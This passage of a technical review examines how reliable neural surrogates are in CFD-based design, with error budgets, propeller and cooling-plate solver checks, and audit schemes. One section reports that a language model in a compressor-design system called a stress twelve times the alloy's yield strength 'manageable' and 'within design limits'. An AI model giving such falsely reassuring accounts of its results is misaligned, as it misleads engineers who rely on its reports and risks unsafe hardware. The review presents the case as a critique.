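Later workshops added harder cases. *Summary of Data from the Sixth AIAA CFD Drag Prediction Workshop* includes a study of buffet and another of the drag added by an engine's housing and its mount. The seventh workshop concentrated on flow that separates from the wing behind a shock wave (Keye, Brodersen and Melber-Wilkending, 2024, *Summary of DLR Results from the Seventh AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop*). RANS turbulence models are least reliable in separated flow, and an optimiser can choose a design with separated flow if the surrogate doesn't predict the separation.

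### One error budget for a drag prediction

An engineer who wants to know how far a surrogate's drag might be from the real drag has to add up three errors. Suppose the typical surrogate error is 3 counts, the mesh error is 4 and the model error is 10. If they are independent, the total is

√(3² + 4² + 10²) = 11.2 counts

The table changes only the surrogate's error:

| Surrogate error in counts | Total error in counts |
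|---|---|
| 20 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 10.8 |
| 0 | 10.8 |

Halving the surrogate's error from 20 to 10 counts cuts the total error by 8 counts, but reducing it from 3 to 0 cuts the total by only 0.4. When the surrogate's error is a third of the other errors combined, eliminating it would reduce the total by only about 5%. Halving the model error would reduce the total much more, from 11.2 to 7.1 counts.

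Errors that aren't independent can add up to more than this. If all three pushed the drag the same way, the total would be 17 counts.

The error budget changes when the engineer only wants to know which of two similar wings has less drag, because the solver probably makes nearly the same error on both. Suppose 80% of its 10.8 counts of error is identical for the two wings and cancels, leaving about 2.2 independent counts for each. The solver then contributes about 3 counts of error to the difference in drag. The surrogate's 3 counts per wing contribute 4.2 if they are independent, and the two contributions combine in quadrature to 5.2. A perfect surrogate would reduce the total to 3, so improving the surrogate is still worthwhile.

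The surrogate's share of the error also grows when an optimiser picks the designs. In the Tsinghua airfoil searches, the surrogate's error averaged about 1 count on test airfoils but was 4 to 27 counts on the selected ones.

### A neural surrogate checked against wind-tunnel data

Kirsch and colleagues worked through the whole error budget for a real surrogate. They simulated the NACA 0012 airfoil in ANSYS Fluent, a commercial solver, at three Reynolds numbers and at angles of attack from −10° to 10°. NASA uses this symmetric airfoil as a test case for turbulence models because good wind-tunnel data exist for it. They used the SST turbulence model because it came closer to the experiment than the other model in a preliminary test. They left out steeper angles partly because some of those simulations did not converge.

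Their surrogate is a small neural network that predicts the lift and drag coefficients from the Reynolds number and the angle. In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a different part of the data for testing, its drag predictions had an RMSE of about 2 counts relative to the solver's values.

The other entries in the budget were:

- **Mesh error.** The GCI was generally below 10 counts for drag. Lift and drag changed by less than 5% on average between the first two meshes and by a similar amount between the next two, although the second change should have been much smaller. If the two changes were equal, the observed order would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. Kirsch and colleagues avoid this by never using an order below 0.5. With a safety factor of 3, the GCI is then about 7 times the last change, so it is a cautious estimate.
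- **Experimental error.** The wind-tunnel report gives no full uncertainty, only that repeated drag measurements agreed within 2 counts. Kirsch and colleagues used that figure.
- **Surrogate error.** They ran the network 100 times and, at each angle, took the difference between the highest and the average prediction. This was nearly always below 10%. It measures how much the answer varies between runs, and it misses any error that all the runs share.
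- **Input error.** They did not estimate it for lack of time and resources, and they warn that it could be significant.

They added the surrogate's uncertainty to the V&V 20 formula as a fourth squared term, then compared the predictions with wind tunnel measurements. Errors were below 20% over most of the range, except for lift near 0°, where the true value is close to zero. This airfoil has roughly 80 counts of drag at small angles, so a 20% error would be about 16 counts, or about eight times the surrogate's RMSE.

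The surrogate's error against the experiment closely followed the solver's, and Kirsch and colleagues conclude that most of it came from the simulations used for training. At some angles the surrogate was closer to the experiment than the solver was, but only because its small deviations from the solver happened to be in the right direction. Comparing a surrogate only with its solver would not show whether such deviations bring it closer to the experiment or further from it.

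The estimated uncertainty was also too small to cover most of the measurements, so the solver has a model error under these conditions. Kirsch and colleagues suggest correcting the surrogate for this bias, which seems sensible for this airfoil, but the same correction would be a guess for any other shape.

The study is good evidence that solver error can dominate, but its prediction task was easy because the shape never changed and the two inputs stayed within narrow ranges. The surrogate was about as accurate at a Reynolds number of 4 million, which lay between two simulated values but was not itself simulated, as it was elsewhere. Surrogates for generated blades have to handle changes of shape, so their own errors usually make up a larger share of the total error.

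### "High fidelity" is relative

"High-fidelity" means only that a solver is more accurate than something else. Fazliani and colleagues call XFoil the high-fidelity environment for airfoils in a benchmark that compares it with NeuralFoil. One XFoil run takes them about half a second on one processor core, whereas the benchmark's high-fidelity simulation of a delta wing takes about 450 core-hours, roughly three million times as much computing time.

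XFoil is a reasonable reference for ordinary airfoils at low speed. It combines a frictionless outer flow with a simplified calculation of the thin layer near the surface, so it can't predict large regions of separated flow or strong shock waves well. The 9% gap that Fazliani and colleagues found on their best airfoil is between NeuralFoil and XFoil, and it doesn't include XFoil's own error relative to wind-tunnel measurements.

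Yu and colleagues used the vortex-lattice program VSPAERO as the reference for their business-jet generator. A fast program was a practical choice for early design, when engineers compare many rough layouts. Problems arise when later readers mistake agreement with such a program for agreement with a RANS solver or with the aircraft.

### Two ship-propeller studies

Two studies from 2026 generate ship propellers and check them with fast propeller programs. In *Generative Design of Ship Propellers using Conditional Flow Matching*, Krüger, Diaz and colleagues (2026) use OpenProp, which replaces each blade with a line of vortices and takes about ten seconds per propeller. They call it low-fidelity and say they chose it to build a large dataset.

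They describe each propeller by six numbers, including the number of blades, and by three performance values:

- The highest efficiency the propeller reaches.
- The advance ratio at which it reaches that efficiency. This is the distance the propeller moves forward per turn, divided by its diameter.
- The thrust coefficient at that point, which is the thrust scaled for size and rotation speed.

The OpenProp simulations used the same drag coefficient, 0.008, for every section of every blade. The reported efficiencies therefore omit any effect of blade shape on section drag. The simulations also leave out the ship's hull.

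In one test, Krüger and colleagues designed a propeller for a light motorboat. They fixed the advance ratio at 1.209 and the thrust coefficient at 0.1402, left the efficiency free, and generated 100 designs. Only seven met the targets according to the surrogates, and all seven also stayed within the engine's torque limit. They then ran OpenProp on two of the seven:

| Design | Quantity | Target | Surrogate | OpenProp |
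|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blades | Efficiency | 0.7847 | 0.7856 | 0.7827 |
| 4 blades | Advance ratio | 1.209 | 1.2138 | 1.214 |
| 4 blades | Thrust coefficient | 0.1402 | 0.1391 | 0.141 |
| 5 blades | Efficiency | 0.8082 | 0.8081 | 0.8078 |
| 5 blades | Advance ratio | 1.209 | 1.2172 | 1.21 |
| 5 blades | Thrust coefficient | 0.1402 | 0.1393 | 0.1422 |

The largest miss is the five-blade propeller's thrust, which is 1.4% above target. The surrogate predicted it would be 0.6% below target, so it got both the direction and the size of the miss wrong. These errors are still small, and both designs are good by OpenProp's standards.

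However, two successes out of two are weak evidence about the other five designs, since the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 16% to 100%. It is also unknown how many of the 93 rejected designs would have passed in OpenProp, although simulating all 100 at ten seconds each would have taken about 17 minutes. Krüger and colleagues suggest that the low pass rate may come from leaving the efficiency free, since up to 100% of designs passed in other tests where they fixed it.

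In *AI-Driven Performance-to-Design Generation and Optimization of Marine Propellers*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated more than 20,000 propellers from 30 expert designs, describing each with 162 numbers. They calculated the propellers' performance with PROPELEMENTS, a commercial propeller program. Their surrogate has an R² of 0.9990 for thrust and 0.9946 for efficiency.

These scores make the surrogate look more accurate than it is. The efficiency RMSE is 0.0164, or 1.6 percentage points, which is a large error for a designer choosing between two good propellers. R² is high because efficiency varies widely across the test set, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the set includes many operating points where no ship would run. Chen and colleagues also split their 278,760 samples at random, with about 14 samples per propeller, so many propellers in the test set were probably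 also in the training set at other speeds.

They did check the generated propellers with PROPELEMENTS as well as with the surrogate. They trained the same generative model, a conditional variational autoencoder, with four learning rates, a setting that controls how fast training adjusts the model. The table gives the average efficiency error of the generated designs relative to their targets:

| Learning rate | Error according to surrogate | Error according to PROPELEMENTS |
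|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.0001 | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.00005 | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.00001 | 5.2% | 4.3% |

A learning rate of 0.0001 gives the best result in both columns, but the worst learning rate differs between them. The surrogate made the designs look worse than they were in all four cases, the opposite of what happened with Du and colleagues' compressor blades. Here the errors of the generative model and the surrogate look largely unrelated. Combining the surrogate's test-set efficiency error of about 3.1% with the best model's 1.6% gives √(3.1² + 1.6²) = 3.5%, close to the 3.8% obtained with the surrogate.

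PROPELEMENTS also produced the training data, so the 1.6% is the designs' error according to that program. Chen and colleagues plan to check designs for crew boats with CFD, which they say can take days for a single propeller.

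## Checking generated designs with the solver

Few groups can run the solver on every generated design, so an engineer has to decide which designs to run, how many runs are enough, and whether to train on the results.

### Which designs to run

Any design that someone intends to build needs its own solver run. That run shows whether the design performs as predicted, but it is weak evidence about other designs from the same system.

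Running a random sample of generated designs through the solver gives an estimate of the surrogate's average error on such designs and the share that meet their targets. Running the most extreme designs, such as those with many dimensions near their limits or with the lowest surrogate confidence, finds failures faster, but it can't give a failure rate for generated designs overall because the engineer picked designs that were likely to fail.

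A random sample can also miss the errors that matter most in a search. Suppose a surrogate greatly overestimates the performance of 1% of blades. A random sample of 30 blades has a 74% chance of containing none of them. But a pool of 100 candidates has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and the surrogate may well rank that blade first.

Ma and Zhao found an extreme case in which checking random candidates did not reveal how often a surrogate would pick overrated ones. They trained two linear surrogates the same way to predict how well a classifier would perform with different settings. One overrated 24.7% of random candidates and the other 25.2%. Each surrogate then repeatedly picked the candidate it rated highest out of 1,000. One never picked an overrated candidate, and the other always did.

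To find out how designs chosen using the surrogate perform, an engineer therefore has to repeat the whole search with different targets or starting points and run the solver on each selected design.

### How many runs are enough

Yang, Xia and colleagues give a 95% interval starting at 69% for ten valid wings out of ten. The lower limit is 69% because a system with that success rate would still produce ten successes in ten runs about 2.5% of the time, and a 95% interval conventionally excludes 2.5% at each end.

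The same calculation works for failures. If 10% of designs fail, 30 runs in a row will finish without a failure about 4% of the time, so 30 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of about 10%. That is the upper limit at one-sided 95% confidence. At the 97.5% confidence used for the ten wings, the limit is nearly 12%.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (5% chance of error) | Same, with 2.5% |
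|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% |

A handy shortcut for the middle column is to divide 3 by the number of runs.

Finding an error that all designs share takes far fewer runs than finding a rare failure. Suppose a surrogate overpredicts efficiency by 0.010 on average, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.003 from blade to blade. The average error over five runs is then uncertain by only about 0.0013, less than a seventh of the offset, so five runs would expose it. Ten runs give a good estimate of the typical error but are very poor evidence about rare failures.

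### What the runs cost

The compute needed per solver run varies more than two-hundredfold among the studies covered so far. In *Risk-Aware Generative Inpainting for Optimized Design Editing of EV Battery Cooling Channels* (Jeong, Lee and Kang, 2026), simulating a battery cooling plate took about ten minutes on 64 cores, or roughly 11 core-hours.

| Simulation | Core-hours per run | 30 runs | 300 runs |
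|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional wing section | 1.6 | 48 | 480 |
| Battery cooling plate | 11 | 320 | 3,200 |
| Compressor rotor, one operating point | 15 | 450 | 4,500 |
| Aircraft wing at three speeds | 30 | 910 | 9,100 |
| Race-car wing | 50 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Gas turbine combustor | 96 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| Delta wing at high fidelity | 450 | 13,500 | 135,000 |

Thirty solver runs usually take little computing time compared with generating the training data. They would have added about 2% to the computing time for the combustor dataset and 4% for the race-car wing dataset. Three hundred runs would have added 23% and 39%, so few groups have the computing time to rule out a 1% failure rate.

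The comparison with the resources used for training doesn't help people who download someone else's dataset and have no solver set up. Reproducing the original solver settings may take them more effort than running the solver.

### 240 cooling plates

Jeong and colleagues at KAIST carried out one of the best solver checks among recent studies. They designed cooling plates that sit under an electric car's battery pack and carry coolant through one continuous winding channel. Each design's score combines the plate's average temperature, how uneven the temperature is, the pressure drop and the number of corners. A lower score is better.

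Jeong and colleagues improve an existing channel by erasing a square window and letting a diffusion model redraw it. The redrawn part differs every time, so a second model ranks places by how likely an edit there is to help. They compared 20 edits at the top-ranked places with 20 edits at random places.

The surrogate was an image-recognition network. It predicted the solver's score with an R² of 0.994 on the 2,000 simulated layouts used for training. Jeong and colleagues don't say that they held out any of these layouts, so the 0.994 may partly reflect memorised examples. It also doesn't measure accuracy on edited layouts, which the surrogate had never seen.

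The surrogate scored about a million candidates during the study. Simulating them all would have taken about 11 million core-hours, so Jeong and colleagues ran the solver on 240 edited layouts, which took about 2,600 core-hours.

Those 240 layouts form 120 pairs, one for each combination of 30 starting layouts and four versions of the method. In each pair, one plate had edits at the ranked places and the other had edits at random places. The surrogate and the solver agreed on which plate was better in 116 of the 120 pairs, or 96.7%.

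The 95% interval for that 96.7% rate is 91.7% to 98.7% if the pairs are independent. Jeong and colleagues point out that they aren't, because all four versions use the same 30 starting layouts. If the surrogate misjudges an unusual layout, it may do so four times. In the worst case, the four pairs from each layout would always agree or disagree together, leaving only 30 independent results and an interval of about 83% to 99%.

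Several other choices make the check stronger:

- The 30 starting layouts came from a deliberately harder set with longer channels. On average, its temperature and pressure drop lay about 2.8 standard deviations above those of the training layouts.
- Jeong and colleagues tested whether the ranked edits only appeared better because the surrogate misjudged them. The advantage on each layout was almost unrelated to the surrogate's error there, with correlations below 0.11 in all sixteen tests.
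- They chose the main comparison before seeing the data. When they repeated one configuration with five random seeds, the seed they had chosen gave the largest advantage (0.132, against an average of 0.094), and they report both.

For one starting layout, they simulated the original plate and the final plates from eight repeats of each method. The surrogate's average error on these 17 plates was 0.051, three to four times its average error of 0.014 on the training collection. But the scores spanned a range of 1.40, so the error was still small enough for the surrogate to tell good plates from bad ones.

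The surrogate also overrated poor layouts more than good ones, so it understated the advantage of the ranked edits over the random edits. The ranked edits' average improvement was larger by 0.40 according to the surrogate and by 0.50 according to the solver.

In a separate test, a search with 1,600 redrawings per plate produced improvements that the solver confirmed for medium and large windows but not for the smallest. The surrogate's error more than tripled outside the range of pressure drops in the training data. Jeong and colleagues kept the checked designs inside that range, so the 96.7% doesn't apply beyond it.

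They also describe a bug that shows why such checks matter. An earlier version of their program passed layouts to the surrogate without the inlet and outlet channels. The program reported no error and the scores looked plausible, but their correlation with the solver's results was about 0.04, and the comparison ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

### Eight optimised car shapes

Leibovici, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *CANTO*, report a smaller check that also went well. CANTO is an NVIDIA surrogate that works directly on the curved surfaces in a computer-aided design file, without a mesh. The researchers trained it on 400 simulations of the Ahmed body, a simplified car shape described by six dimensions.

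Leibovici and colleagues then searched for the shape with the least drag, given a minimum volume and a limit on lift. They did this for nine minimum volumes, two of which gave the same shape, leaving eight distinct designs. They ran all eight through the solver with the same mesh density, time steps and averaging period as the original dataset.

The table gives the reduction in drag, in counts, compared with the best car in the dataset that met the same limits.

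| Minimum volume in litres | Reduction predicted by surrogate | Reduction found by solver |
|---|---|---|
| 70 and 80 | 301 | 281 |
| 90 | 218 | 182 |
| 100 | 474 | 468 |
| 110 | 313 | 291 |
| 120 | 393 | 348 |
| 130 | 263 | 285 |
| 140 | 385 | 334 |
| 150 | 181 | 131 |

The surrogate's drag was within 2.2% of the solver's for every design, and the solver reproduced about 92% of the predicted drag reduction. In the Tsinghua airfoil searches, the ordinary surrogate search achieved only 56% to 81% of the improvement it predicted.

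The surrogate still underestimated drag on seven of the eight cars, as expected when a search favours errors that make a design look better. Eight out of eight is also a small sample, and would be compatible with a true rate of 63% even if the designs were independent. Leibovici and colleagues also took the 2.2% from the results instead of setting it beforehand.

Both studies kept their designs within the range of the training data, which helps explain why the predictions held up. The car search also had only six dimensions. A six-dimensional box has 64 corners, so 400 simulations can cover it reasonably well. The ShapeBench cars with almost no predicted drag came from a 20-dimensional box, which has about a million corners, too many for 12,000 simulations to cover. In the plate study by Jeong and colleagues, it also helped that each edit redrew only part of a valid channel.

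Both groups also ran the checks with the solver that had produced the training data, so a change of settings couldn't add to the error. The agreement is therefore not evidence that the solver itself is accurate.

The true improvements were also large compared with the surrogate's errors. The smallest gain in the car study was 131 counts, and the largest error was 51. A search for a 20-count gain with the same surrogate could easily have failed.

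Leibovici and colleagues report 48 hours of CFD per car but not the number of cores, so readers can't calculate how many core-hours the check took.

### Audits and licences

Both studies checked their results after the fact. Ma and Zhao ask how much checking a surrogate needs before an engineer can rely on its choices without running every one of them. They call the test an audit, and it imitates the way the surrogate will be used:

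1. Draw a pool of candidates as large as the ones in the real search.
2. Let the surrogate pick the best candidate.
3. Run the true evaluation, such as a solver run, on that candidate only.
4. Repeat with new pools and count how often the pick falls short of a set standard.

A surrogate that passes comes with a guarantee, at a stated confidence level, about its future picks. Showing that at most 1% of picks fail takes about 300 rounds, as in the last row of the table of clean runs.

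A weaker licence, which takes 120 rounds, guarantees a minimum value that at least 80% of later picks will reach. Ma and Zhao issued 12 such licences for surrogates that predicted the accuracy of image-recognition networks. All 12 held, with 3% to 10% of picks falling below the minimum.

The strongest licence guarantees that the surrogate rarely misses a much better candidate. For pools of 100 candidates and a failure rate of 10%, it requires at least 5,990 solver runs. On the compressor rotor, these would take about 90,000 core-hours, compared with 1,800 for 120 runs.

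Du and colleagues ran the solver on 130 blades, which would have been enough for a 120-round audit. But those blades came straight from the generative model, so the runs measure how well the generator meets its targets, not how a blade performs after the surrogate has picked it from many others.

A licence covers one trained surrogate and one source of candidates. Retraining the surrogate or changing the candidates or the task voids it. Ma and Zhao tested this by applying the image-recognition surrogates to two other sets of images. They renewed each licence with 120 new evaluations, and all 24 renewed licences held.

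An audit saves evaluations only if the engineer needs enough designs. In one experiment, Ma and Zhao looked for candidates in the top 1%, which takes about 100 evaluations per success when picking at random. With a licensed surrogate, each success took about 4 evaluations, plus 320 at the start for training and the audit. A single design therefore takes about 324 evaluations with the surrogate and 100 with random picking. From the fourth design onwards, the surrogate needs fewer evaluations in total, and at 100 designs it needs about a fourteenth as many.

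The scheme also rules out using a surrogate's predictions as evidence for its own choice. Predictions may guide the search, but only true evaluations can support a conclusion. Ma and Zhao construct a case with two candidates in which a program that treats its surrogate's predictions as measurements always selects the wrong one, without running a single true evaluation. In one of their experiments, a badly trained surrogate that nobody checked predicted a value of 0.43, but the candidate it selected achieved 0.34.

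Evaluations in Ma and Zhao's machine-learning tasks always return a number, but CFD runs can fail, and an engineer would have to count failed runs as shortfalls. The guarantees apply to picking from a pool. For them to cover an optimiser that improves a design step by step, each round of the audit would have to be a complete search, which takes little compute as long as the search uses only the surrogate.

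### Training on the checked designs

Solver runs on generated designs make good training data because they cover the region of the design space that the search explores. Once a surrogate has been trained on these runs, they are no longer an independent test of it, so the retrained surrogate needs to be checked against solver runs on new designs.

Yang, Xia and colleagues kept search separate from grading in their wing benchmark. Search methods could learn from the solver runs they requested, but at set points each method also had to recommend one wing, which the researchers graded without returning the score to the method.

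If the solver check shows that the surrogate is off by the same amount on every design, shifting the target is simpler than retraining. If the error varies, or is much larger on designs chosen by the search than on random ones, the engineer can retrain on the chosen designs or make the search more conservative, for instance by optimising a pessimistic estimate.

The choice of designs to add matters a great deal. Ma and Zhao took perfect predictions, raised some of them, and then corrected them one at a time until the surrogate qualified for a licence again. Starting with the highest predictions took 50 to 530 corrections. Correcting predictions at random had not succeeded after 6,400.

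Training a surrogate from scratch favoured the opposite approach. Always adding the candidates with the highest predictions took 1,800 evaluations to reach a licence, while adding evenly spread candidates took 600. A surrogate trained only on designs it already rates highly doesn't learn whether other regions are better or worse. It therefore makes sense to spread the early runs widely and use later ones on the surrogate's top-ranked designs.

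An engineer with 60 solver runs could use 20 on random generated designs and 10 on the best designs from separate searches, then retrain the surrogate on all 30. The other 30 runs would be for a final check of the best designs from new searches. For the compressor rotor, this plan would take 900 core-hours.

### Models that can turn down a request

A generative model normally returns a shape for any request, even one that no shape can meet. Some models also return a warning, so an engineer can reject the design before running the solver on it.

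The flow-matching model of de Campos and colleagues produces, as a by-product, a warning when the requested performance is unlike anything in its training data. It starts from random noise and the requested performance, and changes both step by step into a design and a row of numbers that should be zero. These numbers end up very close to zero for familiar requests but tend to be farther from it for unfamiliar ones, and that distance serves as the warning.

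De Campos and colleagues tested the warning on requests just outside the training data. Its AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.96 for airfoils but only 0.75 for gas turbine combustors. For clearly impossible airfoil requests, such as negative drag, the AUC was above 0.98.

Rejecting the 20% of designs with the strongest warnings reduced the average error of the rest by 8% to 27%, depending on the dataset. That is useful but modest, so the remaining designs still need a solver check. The errors for the airfoils and combustors were calculated with learned surrogates, so it is unknown how well the warnings predict which designs would miss their targets in the solver.

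Researchers who use such a warning should also report how many requests the model rejected. Otherwise, a model could reach a high success rate by rejecting most of them.

### A stress of 10.6 GPa

A solver run helps only if someone compares the result with what the design can tolerate. Du and colleagues' system recommended four compressor blades with calculated stresses of up to 15.3 GPa. The blades' titanium alloy yields at about 0.9 GPa, and even the strongest steels yield at around 2 to 3 GPa.

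The system's language model compared the four blades in a table. The blade it chose had a stress of 10.6 GPa, about twelve times the alloy's yield strength, which the model described in the table as "High but manageable stress". In its recommendation, the model also wrote that the stress "remains within design limits for advanced compressor alloys".

The stress value is probably wrong. For a titanium blade whose tip moves at 450 m/s, a plausible speed for this type of compressor, spinning produces an average stress of roughly 0.3 GPa at the root. Bending and sharp corners raise the peak stress, but are unlikely to raise it to thirty times the average.

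The setup may be the cause. Du and colleagues' list of project files includes a separate "scaled" version of each blade for the stress calculation, while the CFD uses the original size. At a fixed rotational speed, the stress from spinning grows with the square of the blade's size, so a blade enlarged 3.5 times would have about twelve times the stress. They don't give the scale factor, so this explanation is a guess.

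If all four stresses were twelve times too high, the recommended blade's true stress would be 0.88 GPa, at the yield strength with no safety margin. If they were forty times too high, all four blades would be safe. Until someone finds the cause, nobody can tell whether any of the blades would survive.

Du and colleagues report these values and present the example as evidence that their system can weigh structural integrity along with aerodynamics. One line of code comparing each stress with the yield strength would have flagged all four blades.

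### What a paper should report

A reader can judge a solver check if the paper gives:

- the two sets of values that each score compares (target, surrogate or solver);
- the solver, turbulence model, mesh and convergence test, and whether they match those behind the training data;
- how the researchers chose the designs they checked, and from how many;
- the number of designs left after each stage, including failed runs and rejected requests;
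- the number that met the target, with a tolerance set in advance, a 95% interval, and a note on any runs that aren't independent;
- the surrogate's error on the designs a search picked, in physical units and with its sign, next to its error on the test set;
- whether any checked designs went into training, and how the surrogate did on new ones afterwards;
- physical limits such as yield strength as numbers, with a pass or fail for each design;
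- the number of cores and the time per run.
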